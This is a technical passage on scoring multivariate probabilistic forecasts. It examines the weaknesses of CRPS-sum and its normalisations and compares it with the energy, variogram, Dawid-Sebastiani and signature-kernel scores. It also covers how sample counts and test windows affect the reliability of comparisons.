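By 2021, researchers were comparing new models with published CRPS-sum results. Tashiro and colleagues compared CSDI, their diffusion model, with four earlier models by CRPS-sum on five of the six data sets, taking the earlier results from the original papers. In a separate comparison by marginal CRPS, they had to leave out TimeGrad, one of the strongest earlier models, because its paper had not reported that score. To compare a new model with the published ones, a team needed the new model's CRPS-sum on the same data.

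Convenience must also have helped CRPS-sum spread. It can score any forecasting method that draws joint samples, without needing a density, and it reuses code that forecasting libraries already have. It also gives a single number for any number of series.

Copying results from other papers makes comparisons uneven, though. Salinas and colleagues approximated the CRPS from 400 samples at 10 quantile levels, and Tashiro and colleagues from 100 samples at 19 levels. The number of samples alone affects the score, so small differences between papers' scores mean little.

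Papers from 2026 still use CRPS-sum. Moghadas and colleagues also applied their method to Chronos, a large pre-trained forecasting model, without changing its weights, and reported that CRPS-sum on the Brussels data fell from 0.180 to 0.174. Li and colleagues use the CRPS of a total only to supplement two scores designed for whole vectors: the energy score, which extends the CRPS to vectors, and the variogram score, which compares differences between pairs of variables.

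The case for CRPS-sum is strongest when someone needs the total. A grid operator has to match the total load, and the solar company sells the combined output of its plants. *FinStressTS* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated financial returns, sums 50 return series and describes the score as a measure of portfolio-wide accuracy. A plain sum corresponds to investing equal amounts in every asset, so an investor with other holdings should weight the series accordingly before scoring. The total can also cover only part of the data. For example, a river manager needs the total rainfall over the river's catchment, and can compute the CRPS of that total from the same joint samples.

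Elsewhere the total is used only to test forecasts. Few people need the combined traffic of 2,000 Wikipedia pages. The Californian data that Moghadas and colleagues use are speeds, and the sum of the speeds at 358 sensors is meaningful only as a stand-in for their average. Large series also dominate a plain total, as they do the scaled marginal CRPS, so a model can have a good CRPS-sum on the Wikipedia data but forecast most of the pages poorly.

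### The sum of the scores and the score of the sum

The name CRPS-sum can be misread as the sum of the CRPS values of the individual series. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026) define it that way in *ProbRes*, a method that turns point forecasts into distributions, and report this "CRPS_sum" on three data sets. Their score equals the marginal CRPS multiplied by the number of series. In the two-plant example it is 1.0 whatever the forecaster assumes about the weather, while the CRPS of the total ranges from 0 to 2.

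On electricity data, Wang and colleagues' method lowered this score from 0.441 to 0.301 for one forecaster and from 0.655 to 0.292 for another. They take the multivariate results as evidence that the method captures dependence between series. But if they computed the score as they define it, changes in dependence could not have affected it. They also report the energy score, which is sensitive to dependence, and it improved in most of their comparisons. However, the energy score also improves when the marginals do, so it can't show on its own that the method captures dependence. A shuffling test like the one by Li and colleagues would show whether it does.

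A score labelled "CRPS" can actually be CRPS-sum. Sun and colleagues define their score for multivariate series as the CRPS of the total, but label it only "CRPS" in the heading of their results table.

### What to divide by

Authors usually rescale CRPS-sum, as they do the marginal CRPS, to compare scores across data sets. The formula in Salinas and colleagues' supplement has no divisor, but they must have used one for their reported scores. GP-Copula's CRPS-sum on Wikipedia is 0.086, even though its forecast total typically misses by more than a million page views (the mean squared error is 1.9 trillion).

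Later papers state the divisor, and they use different ones. Tashiro and colleagues divide by the sum of the absolute values of all individual outcomes:

Σₜ CRPS(forecast total, observed total) / Σₜ Σᵢ |yᵢₜ|

Sun and colleagues divide by the sum of the absolute observed totals:

Σₜ CRPS(forecast total, observed total) / Σₜ |Σᵢ yᵢₜ|

The two divisors are equal when no value is negative, as in all five of Tashiro and colleagues' data sets. When some values are positive and others negative, they cancel in the total, so Sun and colleagues' divisor is smaller. For example, if one asset gains 3 and another loses 2, the absolute values add up to 5 but the total is 1. A CRPS of 0.5 for that total becomes 0.1 when divided by 5 and stays 0.5 when divided by 1, as Sun and colleagues do.

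The gap widens with the number of series. For 50 independent Gaussian return series with mean zero, the sum of the absolute values is on average about 7 times the absolute value of the total. A perfect forecast would score about 0.10 by Tashiro and colleagues' formula and 0.71 by Sun and colleagues'. Someone who compared those scores without checking the formulas would conclude that one forecaster was far better.

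Under Sun and colleagues' formula, a forecast of exactly zero every time scores 1, and a perfect Gaussian forecast of returns whose direction nobody can predict scores about 0.71. DeepAR, an established neural forecaster, scored 0.73 to 0.74 in their five simulated markets where calm and turbulent periods alternate. Those scores are close to the best possible there, although a CRPS equal to 73% of the typical outcome would look poor in most settings.

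Li and colleagues avoid dividing by outcomes. They standardise each variable using its mean and standard deviation in the training data, add up the standardised values, and standardise that total in the same way. A quiet test period then can't push the denominator towards zero, and the forecaster can't influence it. But this is a different total, in which a small plant counts as much as a large one. Their solar score of 0.169 and the 0.337 that Salinas and colleagues reported for GP-Copula on solar data therefore measure different things.

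## Which forecast errors does CRPS-sum miss, and do other scores catch them?

CRPS-sum misses every forecast error that leaves the distribution of the total unchanged. It is the ordinary CRPS of the total, so a forecast's expected score exceeds the best possible one by the squared difference between the forecast and true cumulative distributions of the total, integrated over all thresholds. This excess is never negative, so CRPS-sum is proper. But it is zero for any forecast with the right distribution for the total, however wrong the forecast is about the separate series, so CRPS-sum is not strictly proper.

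*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) describes a general way to build proper scores by applying the same transformation to the forecast and the outcome, then scoring the results with a proper rule. CRPS-sum does this by adding the series together and scoring the total with CRPS, so it misses any error that leaves the forecast distribution of the total unchanged.

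If the two solar plants from the earlier example have unrelated weather, their total is 0, 2 or 4 MWh with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A forecast that plant A will produce all of this total and plant B nothing gets the same average CRPS-sum as a correct forecast for both plants. So does an otherwise correct forecast that is 100 MWh too high for plant A and 100 MWh too low for plant B.

### The cost of a misjudged spread

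A forecast with correct marginals and wrong dependence usually gets the distribution of the total wrong too, and then it does pay a price. For Gaussian series we can calculate that price exactly. Suppose the total is really N(0, σ²), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the forecast for it is N(0, s²). A forecast draw minus the outcome has variance s² + σ², so the average miss is √(2/π)·√(s² + σ²). Subtracting half the average distance between two forecast draws, which is s/√π, gives

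average CRPS-sum = √(2/π) · √(s² + σ²) − s/√π

The correct forecast, s = σ, scores σ/√π. With r = s/σ, a wrong forecast scores worse by the fraction

√(2(1 + r²)) − r − 1.

For small errors in the spread of the total, the score worsens by about a quarter of the squared relative error, so a forecaster who misjudges the spread by 10% scores only 0.25% worse. Understating the spread can worsen the score by at most 41%, which happens when the forecast puts all its probability on a single value, while overstating it can worsen the score without limit.

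If a forecaster treats two series, each with variance 1, as independent, the forecast total has variance 2. If the true correlation is +0.9, the true variance of the total is 3.8, and the forecast scores 2.2% worse than the best possible. If the true correlation is −0.9, the error in the correlation is just as large, but the true variance is 0.2, and the same forecast scores 53% worse than the best possible.

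With many series, the pattern of the correlations matters more than their size. For example, if 100 series each have variance 1 and are again forecast as independent, the forecast variance of their total is 100.

- If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the true variance is 1,090 and the forecaster scores about 17% worse than the best possible.
- Suppose instead that the series fall into two halves, with a correlation of +0.1 inside each half and −0.1 between the halves. The positive and negative correlations nearly cancel, the true variance is 90, and the forecaster scores less than 0.1% worse.

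CRPS-sum also penalizes a forecaster much more for ignoring dependence than for getting its strength slightly wrong. If the true correlation between every pair of 100 series is 0.5, a forecaster who assumes 0.6 scores only 0.2% worse than one who assumes 0.5.

### Koochali and colleagues' sensitivity study

Koochali and colleagues found the asymmetry between positive and negative correlations by simulation. They drew data from two standard normal series, varied the true correlation between −1 and +1, and measured how much worse forecasts that assumed other correlations scored than the correct forecast. The energy score, which replaces the absolute differences in the CRPS with distances between vectors, responded in the same way to positive and negative correlations. CRPS-sum responded strongly when the true correlation was negative and hardly at all when it was positive. Koochali and colleagues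 concluded that nobody can reliably interpret CRPS-sum or use it to compare models on real data, because the true correlations are unknown.

The Gaussian formula explains this result. The total of two unit-variance series has variance 2(1 + ρ), where ρ is their correlation. When ρ is close to −1, the total barely varies, so almost any other forecast greatly overstates its spread, and the percentage increase in the average score has no upper limit. When ρ is close to +1, almost any other forecast understates the spread, which can raise the average score by at most 41%. Forecasting a correlation of −0.9 when the true value is +0.9 raises the average score by 22%, while the reverse mistake raises it by 97%.

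Their conclusion is too strong in one respect. CRPS-sum is proper at every correlation, so the asymmetry never gives a wrong forecast a better average score than the correct one. It does affect how far the correct forecast leads and how two wrong forecasts rank. Whether it is a fault depends on the purpose. If two plants offset each other almost exactly, their total is nearly certain, and a company that sells the total should count a wide forecast as a bad one. The asymmetry is more of a concern when CRPS-sum is used as a general test of dependence, because plants under the same weather and roads in the same rush hour tend to have positive correlations, where the penalty is limited.

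### The exchange-rate test

Koochali and colleagues also built two deliberately crude forecasters and ran them on the exchange-rate data, which cover eight currencies, against GP-Copula.

- **Averaged forecast:** take the last observed values of the eight currencies, average them, and use that one number, plus tiny Gaussian noise, as the forecast for every currency on every future day.
- **No-change forecast:** give each currency its own last observed value, plus tiny noise.

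| Score | GP-Copula | Averaged forecast | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS-sum | 0.0070 | 0.0049 | 0.0048 |
| Marginal CRPS | 0.0092 | 0.4425 | 0.0077 |
| Energy score | 0.0043 | 0.2037 | 0.0032 |

The averaged forecast beats GP-Copula by 30% on CRPS-sum, yet its marginal CRPS is 48 times worse. It predicts the average of the last values for each of the eight series, so its predictions add up to the sum of the last values. Exchange rates move little over 30 days, so this is a good forecast of the total. With two currencies worth 0.2 and 1.8, for example, it would predict 1 for each, which is 0.8 too high for the first and 0.8 too low for the second, and the errors would cancel in the sum.

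By contrast, the no-change forecast beat GP-Copula on all three scores, by 16% on marginal CRPS and 26% on the energy score. A fault peculiar to CRPS-sum therefore can't explain the result, although Koochali and colleagues took it as a sign that CRPS-sum alone doesn't clearly separate dummy models from real ones. More likely GP-Copula was a weak baseline on these data, or the data are so close to a random walk that there was little for any model to learn. The test also has only five windows, so part of the gap may be luck.

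The results were similar for any noise standard deviation up to 0.001, so both crude forecasters were in effect giving point forecasts. Their forecasts of exchange rates a month ahead had almost no spread, yet they scored better than a model with a full distribution.

### What the two scores miss together

Koochali and colleagues recommend checking the marginal CRPS first, and only then using CRPS-sum to see whether the model has learned how the series relate. On the exchange-rate data, the marginal CRPS alone is enough to reject the averaged forecast.

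CRPS and CRPS-sum together still leave a lot untested. When a Gaussian forecast has correct marginals, its CRPS-sum depends on the covariances between series only through their sum. For 137 solar plants, that is a single sum of 9,316 covariances.

Suppose four plants each have an output with standard deviation 1. Plants A and B have a correlation of +0.5, plants C and D have a correlation of −0.5, and all other pairs are uncorrelated. A forecast that swaps the two correlations still has every marginal right and the correct variance for the total, so CRPS and CRPS-sum both give it the same score as the true distribution. Now suppose the company closes C and D for maintenance and promises its buyers an amount that, according to the forecast, A and B will fall short of 10% of the time. The forecast standard deviation of A + B is 1 but the true one is 1.73, so the company fails to deliver 23%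 of the time.

The marginal CRPS and CRPS-sum also miss errors in dependence over time, because both score each hour separately. Shuffling the noon samples independently of the one o'clock samples changes neither score. Suppose a plant's output has a standard deviation of 1 in each of ten daylight hours and a correlation of 0.5 between any two hours. The day's total output then has a standard deviation of 7.4, but a forecast that treats the hours as independent gives 3.2.

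The forecaster published by Li and colleagues assumes that the hours are independent of one another given the past data. They compute all of its scores hour by hour, including the energy and variogram scores, so none of these scores could detect an error in that assumption.

### The energy score covers every direction

For a vector forecast, the energy score is

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

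where X and X′ are independent draws from the joint forecast, y is the vector of outcomes, and ‖·‖ is the ordinary straight-line length of a vector. With a single series it is the CRPS. It is strictly proper for all forecasts with a finite mean, so in principle it catches every error in the joint distribution of whatever variables the vector contains.

A geometric identity connects it to CRPS-sum. Let a be a direction, meaning a list of d weights whose squares add up to 1, and let a·x be the weighted total of x with those weights. Stock (2022), in *Investigations on the discrimination ability of multivariate scoring rules*, gives a proof that the length of any vector is proportional to its average absolute weighted total:

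‖x‖ = γ_d · average over all directions a of |a·x|

The constant γ_d depends only on the number of variables. With two variables it is π/2, because the average of |cos θ| around a circle is 2/π. Apply the identity to X − y and to X − X′, and the energy score becomes

ES(F, y) = γ_d · average over all directions a of CRPS(a·X, a·y)

The energy score is therefore the CRPS averaged over every possible weighted total. CRPS-sum uses only the total with equal weights, and the marginal CRPS uses the d totals that each contain a single series. The energy score is strictly proper because a forecast can match the true distribution's expected score only if it gets the distribution of almost every weighted total right, and together those distributions determine the joint distribution.

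Averaging over every direction makes the score less sensitive to errors confined to a few directions. The table shows how much worse the average score becomes when a forecaster treats correlated Gaussian series as independent. Its variogram column uses the usual setting p = ½ and weights all pairs equally.

| True correlations | CRPS-sum | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 series, +0.9 | 2.2% | 4.3% | 336% |
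| 2 series, −0.9 | 53% | 4.3% | 12% |
| 100 series, all +0.1 | 17% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 100 series, +0.1 within halves, −0.1 between | 0.07% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

For the 100 series with equal correlations, the true variance in direction a is 0.9 + 0.1(Σaᵢ)². The squared sum of the weights averages 1 over all directions, so the forecast variance of 1 is nearly right in most of them. The main exception is the plain total, whose true variance is 10.9 times the forecast variance, but this one direction barely changes the average over all directions. When the series fall into two halves, the exception is the total of one half minus the total of the other. The CRPS of that difference would give the same 17% as CRPS-sum does for equal correlations.

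In practice, the energy score responds well to errors in the mean and the spread but weakly to errors in dependence. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) cites several studies that found the score over-sensitive to the marginal distributions.

Li and colleagues simulated 32 series, so they knew the true covariances and could measure the error in their model's covariances. When they let the model learn correlations that change with recent history, that error fell by 38.5%, while the marginal CRPS was almost unchanged. The CRPS of the standardised total improved by 2.7%, the variogram score by 1.3%, and the energy score by 0.25%.

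A test can detect an error even when it changes the score by only a small percentage, because detection also depends on how much the score varies from one outcome to the next. Stock makes this objection to earlier criticism of the energy score, which compared only percentage changes. In simulations that used a significance test on the score differences, the energy score separated good forecasts from bad ones best overall among the three scores compared. Stock also raised each distance in the energy score to a power β between 0 and 2, and found that powers below the usual 1 typically discriminate better. At β = 2, the score measures only the squared error of the forecast mean.

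### The variogram score compares differences

Waghmare and Ziegel trace the variogram score to an attempt to fix the energy score's weak response to correlations. It compares each observed difference between two series with the difference that the forecast implies:

VS(F, y) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ ( |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ )²

The evaluator chooses the power p, usually ½ or 1, and the weights wᵢⱼ, which can be larger for pairs of nearby sites. For the two solar plants with p = 1, the average predicted difference in output is 0 if the forecast gives both plants the same weather, 1 if it treats their weather as unrelated, and 2 if it gives them opposite weather. If both plants then produce 2 MWh, the observed difference is 0, and the pair adds 0, 1 or 4 to the score, respectively.

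The variogram score is most sensitive to the errors that CRPS-sum detects least well. When two series move closely together, their difference hardly varies, so a forecast that treats them as unrelated greatly overstates that variation. This is why the table has 336% for a true correlation of +0.9 and only 12% for −0.9.

The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on the differences between series, so a forecast that is 50 MWh too high for every plant gets the same score as an unbiased one. As Stock notes, random errors that are the same for every series also cancel in the differences. Two Gaussian series with variance 1 and no correlation have the same variogram score as two series with variance 2 and a correlation of 0.5, because the difference between the series has variance 2 in both cases. CRPS-sum does separate these forecasts, because the total has variance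 2 in the first case and 6 in the second. If the uncorrelated forecast is true, the correlated forecast's CRPS-sum is 10% worse on average.

On real data, the scores can rank models differently. In Li and colleagues' comparison on London electricity meters, their forecaster had a better variogram score than NsDiff, an earlier diffusion model (0.214 against 0.279), but a slightly worse energy score (22.79 against 22.66). The energy score gap is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it doesn't clearly separate the models, whereas the variogram gap is large. Li and colleagues' model also had a better marginal CRPS (0.465 against 0.504), so its better variogram score need not come only from better modelling of dependence.

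### The Dawid-Sebastiani score uses only means and covariances

The Dawid-Sebastiani score is

DSS(F, y) = log det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

where μ is the forecast mean vector and Σ the forecast covariance matrix. The determinant term rewards concentrated forecasts, and the other term penalises outcomes that lie far from the mean, measured relative to the forecast's own spread and correlations. For a Gaussian forecast, the score equals twice the log score, up to a constant.

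Within the Gaussian family it is strictly proper, and it detects dependence errors that the other scores barely register. Treating the 100 weakly correlated series as independent raises its average by 8.0, for either pattern of correlations. In terms of probability densities, the correct forecast makes a typical outcome about 56 times as likely as the independent one does. (Percentages would mean nothing here, since the score can be positive, negative or zero.)

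The Dawid-Sebastiani score depends only on a forecast's mean and covariances, so it misses errors in any other feature of the distribution. For example, a solar plant that produces 0 or 2 MWh with equal probability has mean 1 and variance 1. A Gaussian forecast with the same mean and variance gets the same score as the true distribution, even though it gives the plant a 16% chance of negative output.

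The score also needs an invertible covariance matrix. If the forecast assumes identical weather at both plants, the two outputs are perfectly correlated, the determinant is zero and the score is undefined. The same happens when a forecast consists of too few samples, because a covariance matrix estimated from m samples is never invertible when m is no larger than the number of variables. With 400 samples, the score is undefined for the 963 road-traffic series even at a single hour, and for the whole-day forecast of the 137 solar plants.

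### Scoring one series given another

*Scoring rule nets*, by Roordink and Hess, proposes another extension of the CRPS, called conditional CRPS. With two series, it adds the CRPS of the forecast for series 1 to the CRPS of the forecast for series 2 given the value that series 1 actually took. If the forecast gets the dependence between the series wrong, the conditional forecast for series 2 is also wrong, and its CRPS penalises the error.

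For two Gaussian series with a true correlation of +0.9 or −0.9, treating them as independent raises the conditional CRPS by 39% and the energy score by 4.3%. In simulations by Roordink and Hess, their score also rose faster with errors in the correlation than the energy score or the log score did.

The drawback is that the forecaster must supply conditional distributions. These are easy to write down for a Gaussian model but unavailable from a set of samples, since no two samples share exactly the same value for series 1. Strict propriety is also guaranteed only for distributions that are wholly discrete or wholly continuous. Solar output is neither, because it has a positive probability of being exactly zero and a continuous range above zero.

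### Signature-kernel scores for whole paths

The scores above treat a forecast as a vector, which commonly covers one time step but can cover several. An energy score of the full solar vector of 3,288 values would be strictly proper for the whole day, though dependence errors would be spread over even more directions and so affect the score less.

Signature-kernel scores compare the average signature of the forecast paths with that of the true paths. The signature of a path is an infinite list of numbers that summarises how the series moved and in what order. It begins with the net change in each series, followed by terms for pairs of series that differ according to which one moved first. The score is computed with the signature kernel, a function that measures how similar two paths are by comparing their signatures without writing them out in full.

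Redhead, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting*, tested such a score on simulated series with known correlations across series and over time. They damaged the true forecast in three ways and divided each damaged forecast's score by the true forecast's, so 1.00 means no penalty.

| Score | Dependence over time removed | Dependence across series removed | Random jumps added |
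|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal CRPS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.07 |
| Energy score | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2.93 |
| Variogram score | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| Signature kernel | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.88 |
| Signature kernel, tail version | 1.21 | 1.26 | 5.36 |

Only the signature-kernel scores rose when the forecast lost its dependence over time, but the evidence is thin. Across five repetitions, the standard deviation was 0.06 for the 1.06 and 0.19 for the 1.21, and even the undamaged forecast's tail score varied by 0.23. A single comparison of this kind could easily go the other way.

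Redhead and colleagues proposed the tail version themselves. Before scoring, it replaces ordinary paths in both the forecast and the data with one average path, so that only unusual paths can affect the result. They also built versions that keep the paths that matter for a given decision, such as those where the total load on a group of servers exceeds its planned capacity.

### Matching the score to the decision

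Redhead and colleagues then tested whether each score would pick the most useful forecasting model in practice. The forecasts guided currency investments in one task and the amount of cloud-computing capacity to provide in the other. Marginal CRPS and the energy score did not pick the best model in any of the 20 trials of either task. The variogram score picked it every time for cloud capacity and never for currencies. The versions built for each task picked it in 20 of 20 trials for cloud capacity and 16 of 20 for currencies.

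Those versions succeed partly because they contain the decision they are tested on. For cloud capacity, the variogram score still ranked the full list of models much more accurately than they did, with a rank correlation of 0.92 against 0.42.

Pic and colleagues argue that no single score is enough and that evaluators should combine several simple ones whose limits they understand. A weighted sum of proper scores is also proper, so an evaluator can add the CRPS of chosen subtotals to the marginal CRPS and CRPS-sum. In the example with plants A to D, the CRPS of A + B would have revealed the swapped correlations. The CRPS of a plant's total daily output would reveal a forecast that treats the hours as unrelated.

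The solar company could even score only the 10% quantile of the total for the plants it runs, since its losses depend only on that quantile. But a forecaster could then score well while getting the rest of the distribution, and every plant the company has closed, completely wrong.

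## How many forecast samples and test windows does a reliable comparison need?

A few hundred samples per forecast are enough to estimate CRPS or CRPS-sum roughly, but distinguishing two similar forecasters can take thousands. The number of test windows usually limits a comparison more than the number of samples. About two dozen independent outcomes can be enough to detect a forecaster that ignores the dependence among a hundred correlated series. Detecting one whose spread is 10% too narrow takes about 1,500 independent outcomes, but the usual tests have only 5 to 57 windows.

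### Two estimates from the same samples

The formula E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′| needs averages over the whole forecast distribution, so an evaluator who has only m samples x₁, …, x_m must estimate them. The simplest way is to treat the samples as if they were the entire forecast, each with probability 1/m. This gives the plug-in estimate:

plug-in CRPS = (1/m) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

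The first term is right on average. The second is too small, because m of the m² pairs compare a sample with itself and contribute a distance of zero. The fair estimate divides by the number of real pairs instead:

fair CRPS = (1/m) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m(m − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

In the two-plant example, the four forecast totals were 0, 2, 2 and 4 MWh and the observed total was 4 MWh. The samples' average absolute error is 2. The average distance between samples is 1.5 over all 16 pairs, so the plug-in score is 2 − 1.5/2 = 1.25. Leaving out the 4 pairs that match a sample with itself raises the average distance to 2, so the fair score is 2 − 2/2 = 1. The plug-in score was correct in that example because the four samples described the forecast exactly. If they were random draws from a wider forecast, the fair score would be the better estimate.

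With m samples, the plug-in score exceeds the true CRPS by E|X − X′|/(2m) on average. A perfect forecaster's expected CRPS is half of E|X − X′|, so the plug-in score inflates it by a factor of 1 + 1/m. The increase is 10% with 10 samples, 1% with 100 and 0.25% with 400. The same factor applies to CRPS-sum because it is the CRPS of a single quantity.

Both estimates are quick to compute. The double sum has m² terms, but Jordan and colleagues sort the samples and get the same plug-in value in roughly m log m steps. Subtracting the inflation, which is the average distance between different samples divided by 2m, gives the fair value.

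### The plug-in estimate rewards overconfidence

A wide forecast has a larger E|X − X′| than a narrow one, so the plug-in estimate penalises it more. Fricker, Ferro and Stephenson introduced fair scores in 2013, and Ferro defined them formally in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (2014). (Meteorologists call a set of forecast samples an ensemble.) A score is fair if its average over both samples and outcomes is best when the two have the same distribution. The corrected CRPS goes back to Ferro et al. (2008).

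Ferro illustrates the problem with an event that has probability 1/4 and a forecast of one sample. A forecaster who draws that sample honestly gets an average Brier score of 3/8, while one who always answers "no" gets a better score of 1/4. With a single sample, no useful score can be fair, because a forecaster can always work out the best single value and report it.

Suppose the outcomes are standard normal and the forecaster draws m samples from a normal distribution with the right mean. Ferro calculated the spread that gets the best average plug-in CRPS. The correct spread is 1, but the best-scoring spread is 0.38 with two samples, 0.63 with four and 0.79 with eight. The same calculation gives 0.98 with 100 samples, so the incentive to forecast too narrow a spread shrinks quickly as samples are added. It can still reverse a close ranking. A spread 10% too narrow raises the true CRPS by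 only about 0.26%, and with fewer than 38 samples that forecaster gets a better average plug-in score than a perfect one.

The fair estimate is right only on average. If a forecast consists of two samples, 0 and 100, the average miss is 50 for any outcome between them. Half the distance between the samples is also 50, so the fair score, which is the difference between these two numbers, is zero. A fair score from few samples is a poor measure of a single forecast, so an evaluator should average many such scores.

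The correction may not change a ranking. Ferro compared seasonal rainfall forecasts from two European weather centres. The fair estimate lowered one centre's CRPS from 51 to 49 mm a month and the other's from 42 to 39, without changing their order. The standard errors were 8.8 and 6.5 with either estimate, so chance variation in the outcomes mattered more than the choice of estimate.

### When to use which

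Zamo and Naveau (2017), in *Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information*, recommend the fair estimate for judging what a forecasting system could achieve with unlimited samples, and the plug-in estimate for judging the samples it issued. Their example is a Canadian weather model that issues 21 forecasts at a time. For its forecasts of wind speed at one point in France in 2011, the average CRPS was about 0.75 m/s with the plug-in estimate and about 0.70 m/s with the fair one.

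The Python package scoringrules uses the plug-in estimate by default. Its *Ensemble forecasts* guide explains that people generally have to make decisions from the samples they have, since they don't know the underlying distribution. That is a good reason when a weather service can run its simulator only 21 times. It is weaker for a neural forecaster, which can draw more samples on demand, because m is then the evaluator's choice and not a property of the model.

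The fair estimate is the better choice when forecasters supply different numbers of samples. Under the plug-in estimate, a perfect forecast's CRPS is 9% worse with 10 samples than with 100, and 1% worse with 100 samples than when an exact formula is used. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) recommends a similar correction for the log score when sample numbers differ.

The correction assumes that the samples are independent draws. Ferro shows that no single score is fair for every kind of dependence between samples, and that for some kinds no useful fair score exists.

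### What quantile grids leave out

Many machine-learning evaluators instead estimate quantiles from the samples and average the pinball loss over a fixed grid of levels. Salinas and colleagues used 10 equally spaced levels, and Tashiro and colleagues used 19, from 5% to 95%. Another common grid has nine levels, from 10% to 90%.

A grid that starts at 5% never scores the lowest part of the forecast. For the plant that fails on one day in a hundred, the forecaster who knows this and the one who always forecasts full output have the same quantiles from 5% to 95%. Any of these grids therefore gives them identical scores whatever happens, while the full CRPS gives them slightly different scores. A solar company that faced a fine of 50 per missing unit would promise the 2% quantile of its total, which none of these grids tests.

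Leaving out the tails also raises the score, because the pinball loss is usually smallest there. The 19 levels each represent a slice five percentage points wide, so they cover only the range from 2.5% to 97.5%. For a perfect Gaussian forecast, the 19-level average is 4.8% above the true CRPS and the nine-level average is 9.4% above it. Two papers that scored this forecast on the two grids would report numbers about 4% apart.

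Better placement of the quantiles removes most of this error. With ten levels at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, each quantile represents a ten-point slice of probability, the slices cover the whole distribution, and the average CRPS is only 0.7% too high. Zamo and Naveau call quantiles placed this way optimal, and in their simulations a few tens of them gave a more accurate CRPS than several hundred quantiles at other regular levels. The plug-in estimate is the right one for these quantiles. The fair estimate is too low because it corrects for random sampling, and these quantiles aren't sampled at random.

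Some forecasting methods can supply only a limited set of quantile levels. Zamo and Naveau requested 1,002 quantiles from one such method and got about a hundred different values on average, because the method repeated values to fill the gaps. They advise caution with the average CRPS when fewer than about 30 levels are available, and against using the CRPS of individual forecasts at all. Many foundation models supply nine levels, but these are evenly spaced. Zamo and Naveau placed the available levels at random in their simulations, so the threshold of 30 may be too strict for these models.

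### How noisy is a score from 100 samples?

Removing the bias still leaves random error. Zamo and Naveau fixed one outcome near the centre of a standard normal forecast, drew many sets of samples and computed the fair CRPS from each. Half of the results fell within about 7% of the true value with 100 samples per set, and within 4% with 300. Averaging over many outcomes reduces this random error but not the plug-in bias, so the plug-in average converges to a value that is too high.

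Salinas and colleagues tested the effect of the number of samples, m, on their own benchmark. Raising m from 100 to 600 changed GP-Copula's marginal CRPS, averaged over data sets, from 0.272 to 0.271, and they concluded that using more than 100 samples makes little difference. But the score for another of their models fell from 0.52 to 0.50. This 4% change is as large as many of the differences between published models.

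The check also provides little information about CRPS-sum. The marginal CRPS averages sampling errors across hundreds of series, and these errors partly cancel. CRPS-sum has only one total per time step, so it averages far fewer errors.

### A test of the scores themselves

Marcotte and colleagues measured how often a score can tell a wrong forecast from the right one at realistic values of d, m and n. Their method is a power analysis:

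1. Choose a true distribution over d variables and a forecast with a known error.
2. Draw one outcome from the true distribution. Score it against m samples from the wrong forecast and against m samples from the true distribution, and record the difference between the scores.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the difference.
4. Treat the average difference over n independent windows as normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√n. Count the error as detected if the average is above 1.645σ/√n, a threshold that chance alone would exceed 5% of the time.

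The probability of detection, or statistical power, is then

power = Φ(√n · μ/σ − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. More samples help by reducing σ, but only up to a point, because the outcomes vary too. More windows always help.

Marcotte and colleagues built 19 kinds of forecast error. Eleven affect the marginals, such as a wrong mean, spread or skewness, six affect the correlations, and two give the forecast one cluster of outcomes too many or too few. They made each error just large enough for the log score to detect it 80% of the time with 30 windows. This puts the errors on a common scale, because in theory no test separates two known distributions better than one based on the log score. The mean had to be off by 0.91 standard deviations when it was wrong in one variable, but by only 0.014 in each variable when it was wrong in all 4,096.

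They then tried the other scores on the same errors, with d between 16 and 4,096. The table gives the power at n = 30 for some of the errors, taking the best result over all m and averaging over d. CRPS here means the marginal CRPS with the fair estimate.

| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid-Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mean in one variable | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
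| Wrong mean in every variable | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Skewed data forecast as symmetric | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All pairs correlated, forecast as independent | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Independent data forecast as correlated | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Variables correlated in twos, forecast as independent | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Two clusters forecast as one | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

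A score that is insensitive to an error would still detect it 5% of the time by chance. The marginal CRPS gets 0.08 or 0.09 on every correlation error, slightly above that 0.05 rate, probably because the table takes the best result over many sample sizes. The Dawid-Sebastiani score does best on correlations, but Marcotte and colleagues point out that their data here are Gaussian, which suits that score. No score in the table is reliable for dependence. Matching the log score on missing correlations would take hundreds or thousands of windows with the energy or variogram score.

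Replacing the fair estimate with a 19-level quantile grid changed the CRPS's power by at most 0.12 on any of the 19 errors. The grid loses little power on these errors because they all affect the middle of the distribution as well as the tails.

### Fewer samples than variables

The table shows each score at its best sample size, which is often far larger than the sizes normally used. With at least 1,024 samples and at most 32 variables, the CRPS and the energy score detected a wrong mean about as well as the log score. With fewer samples than variables, their power fell below 20%.

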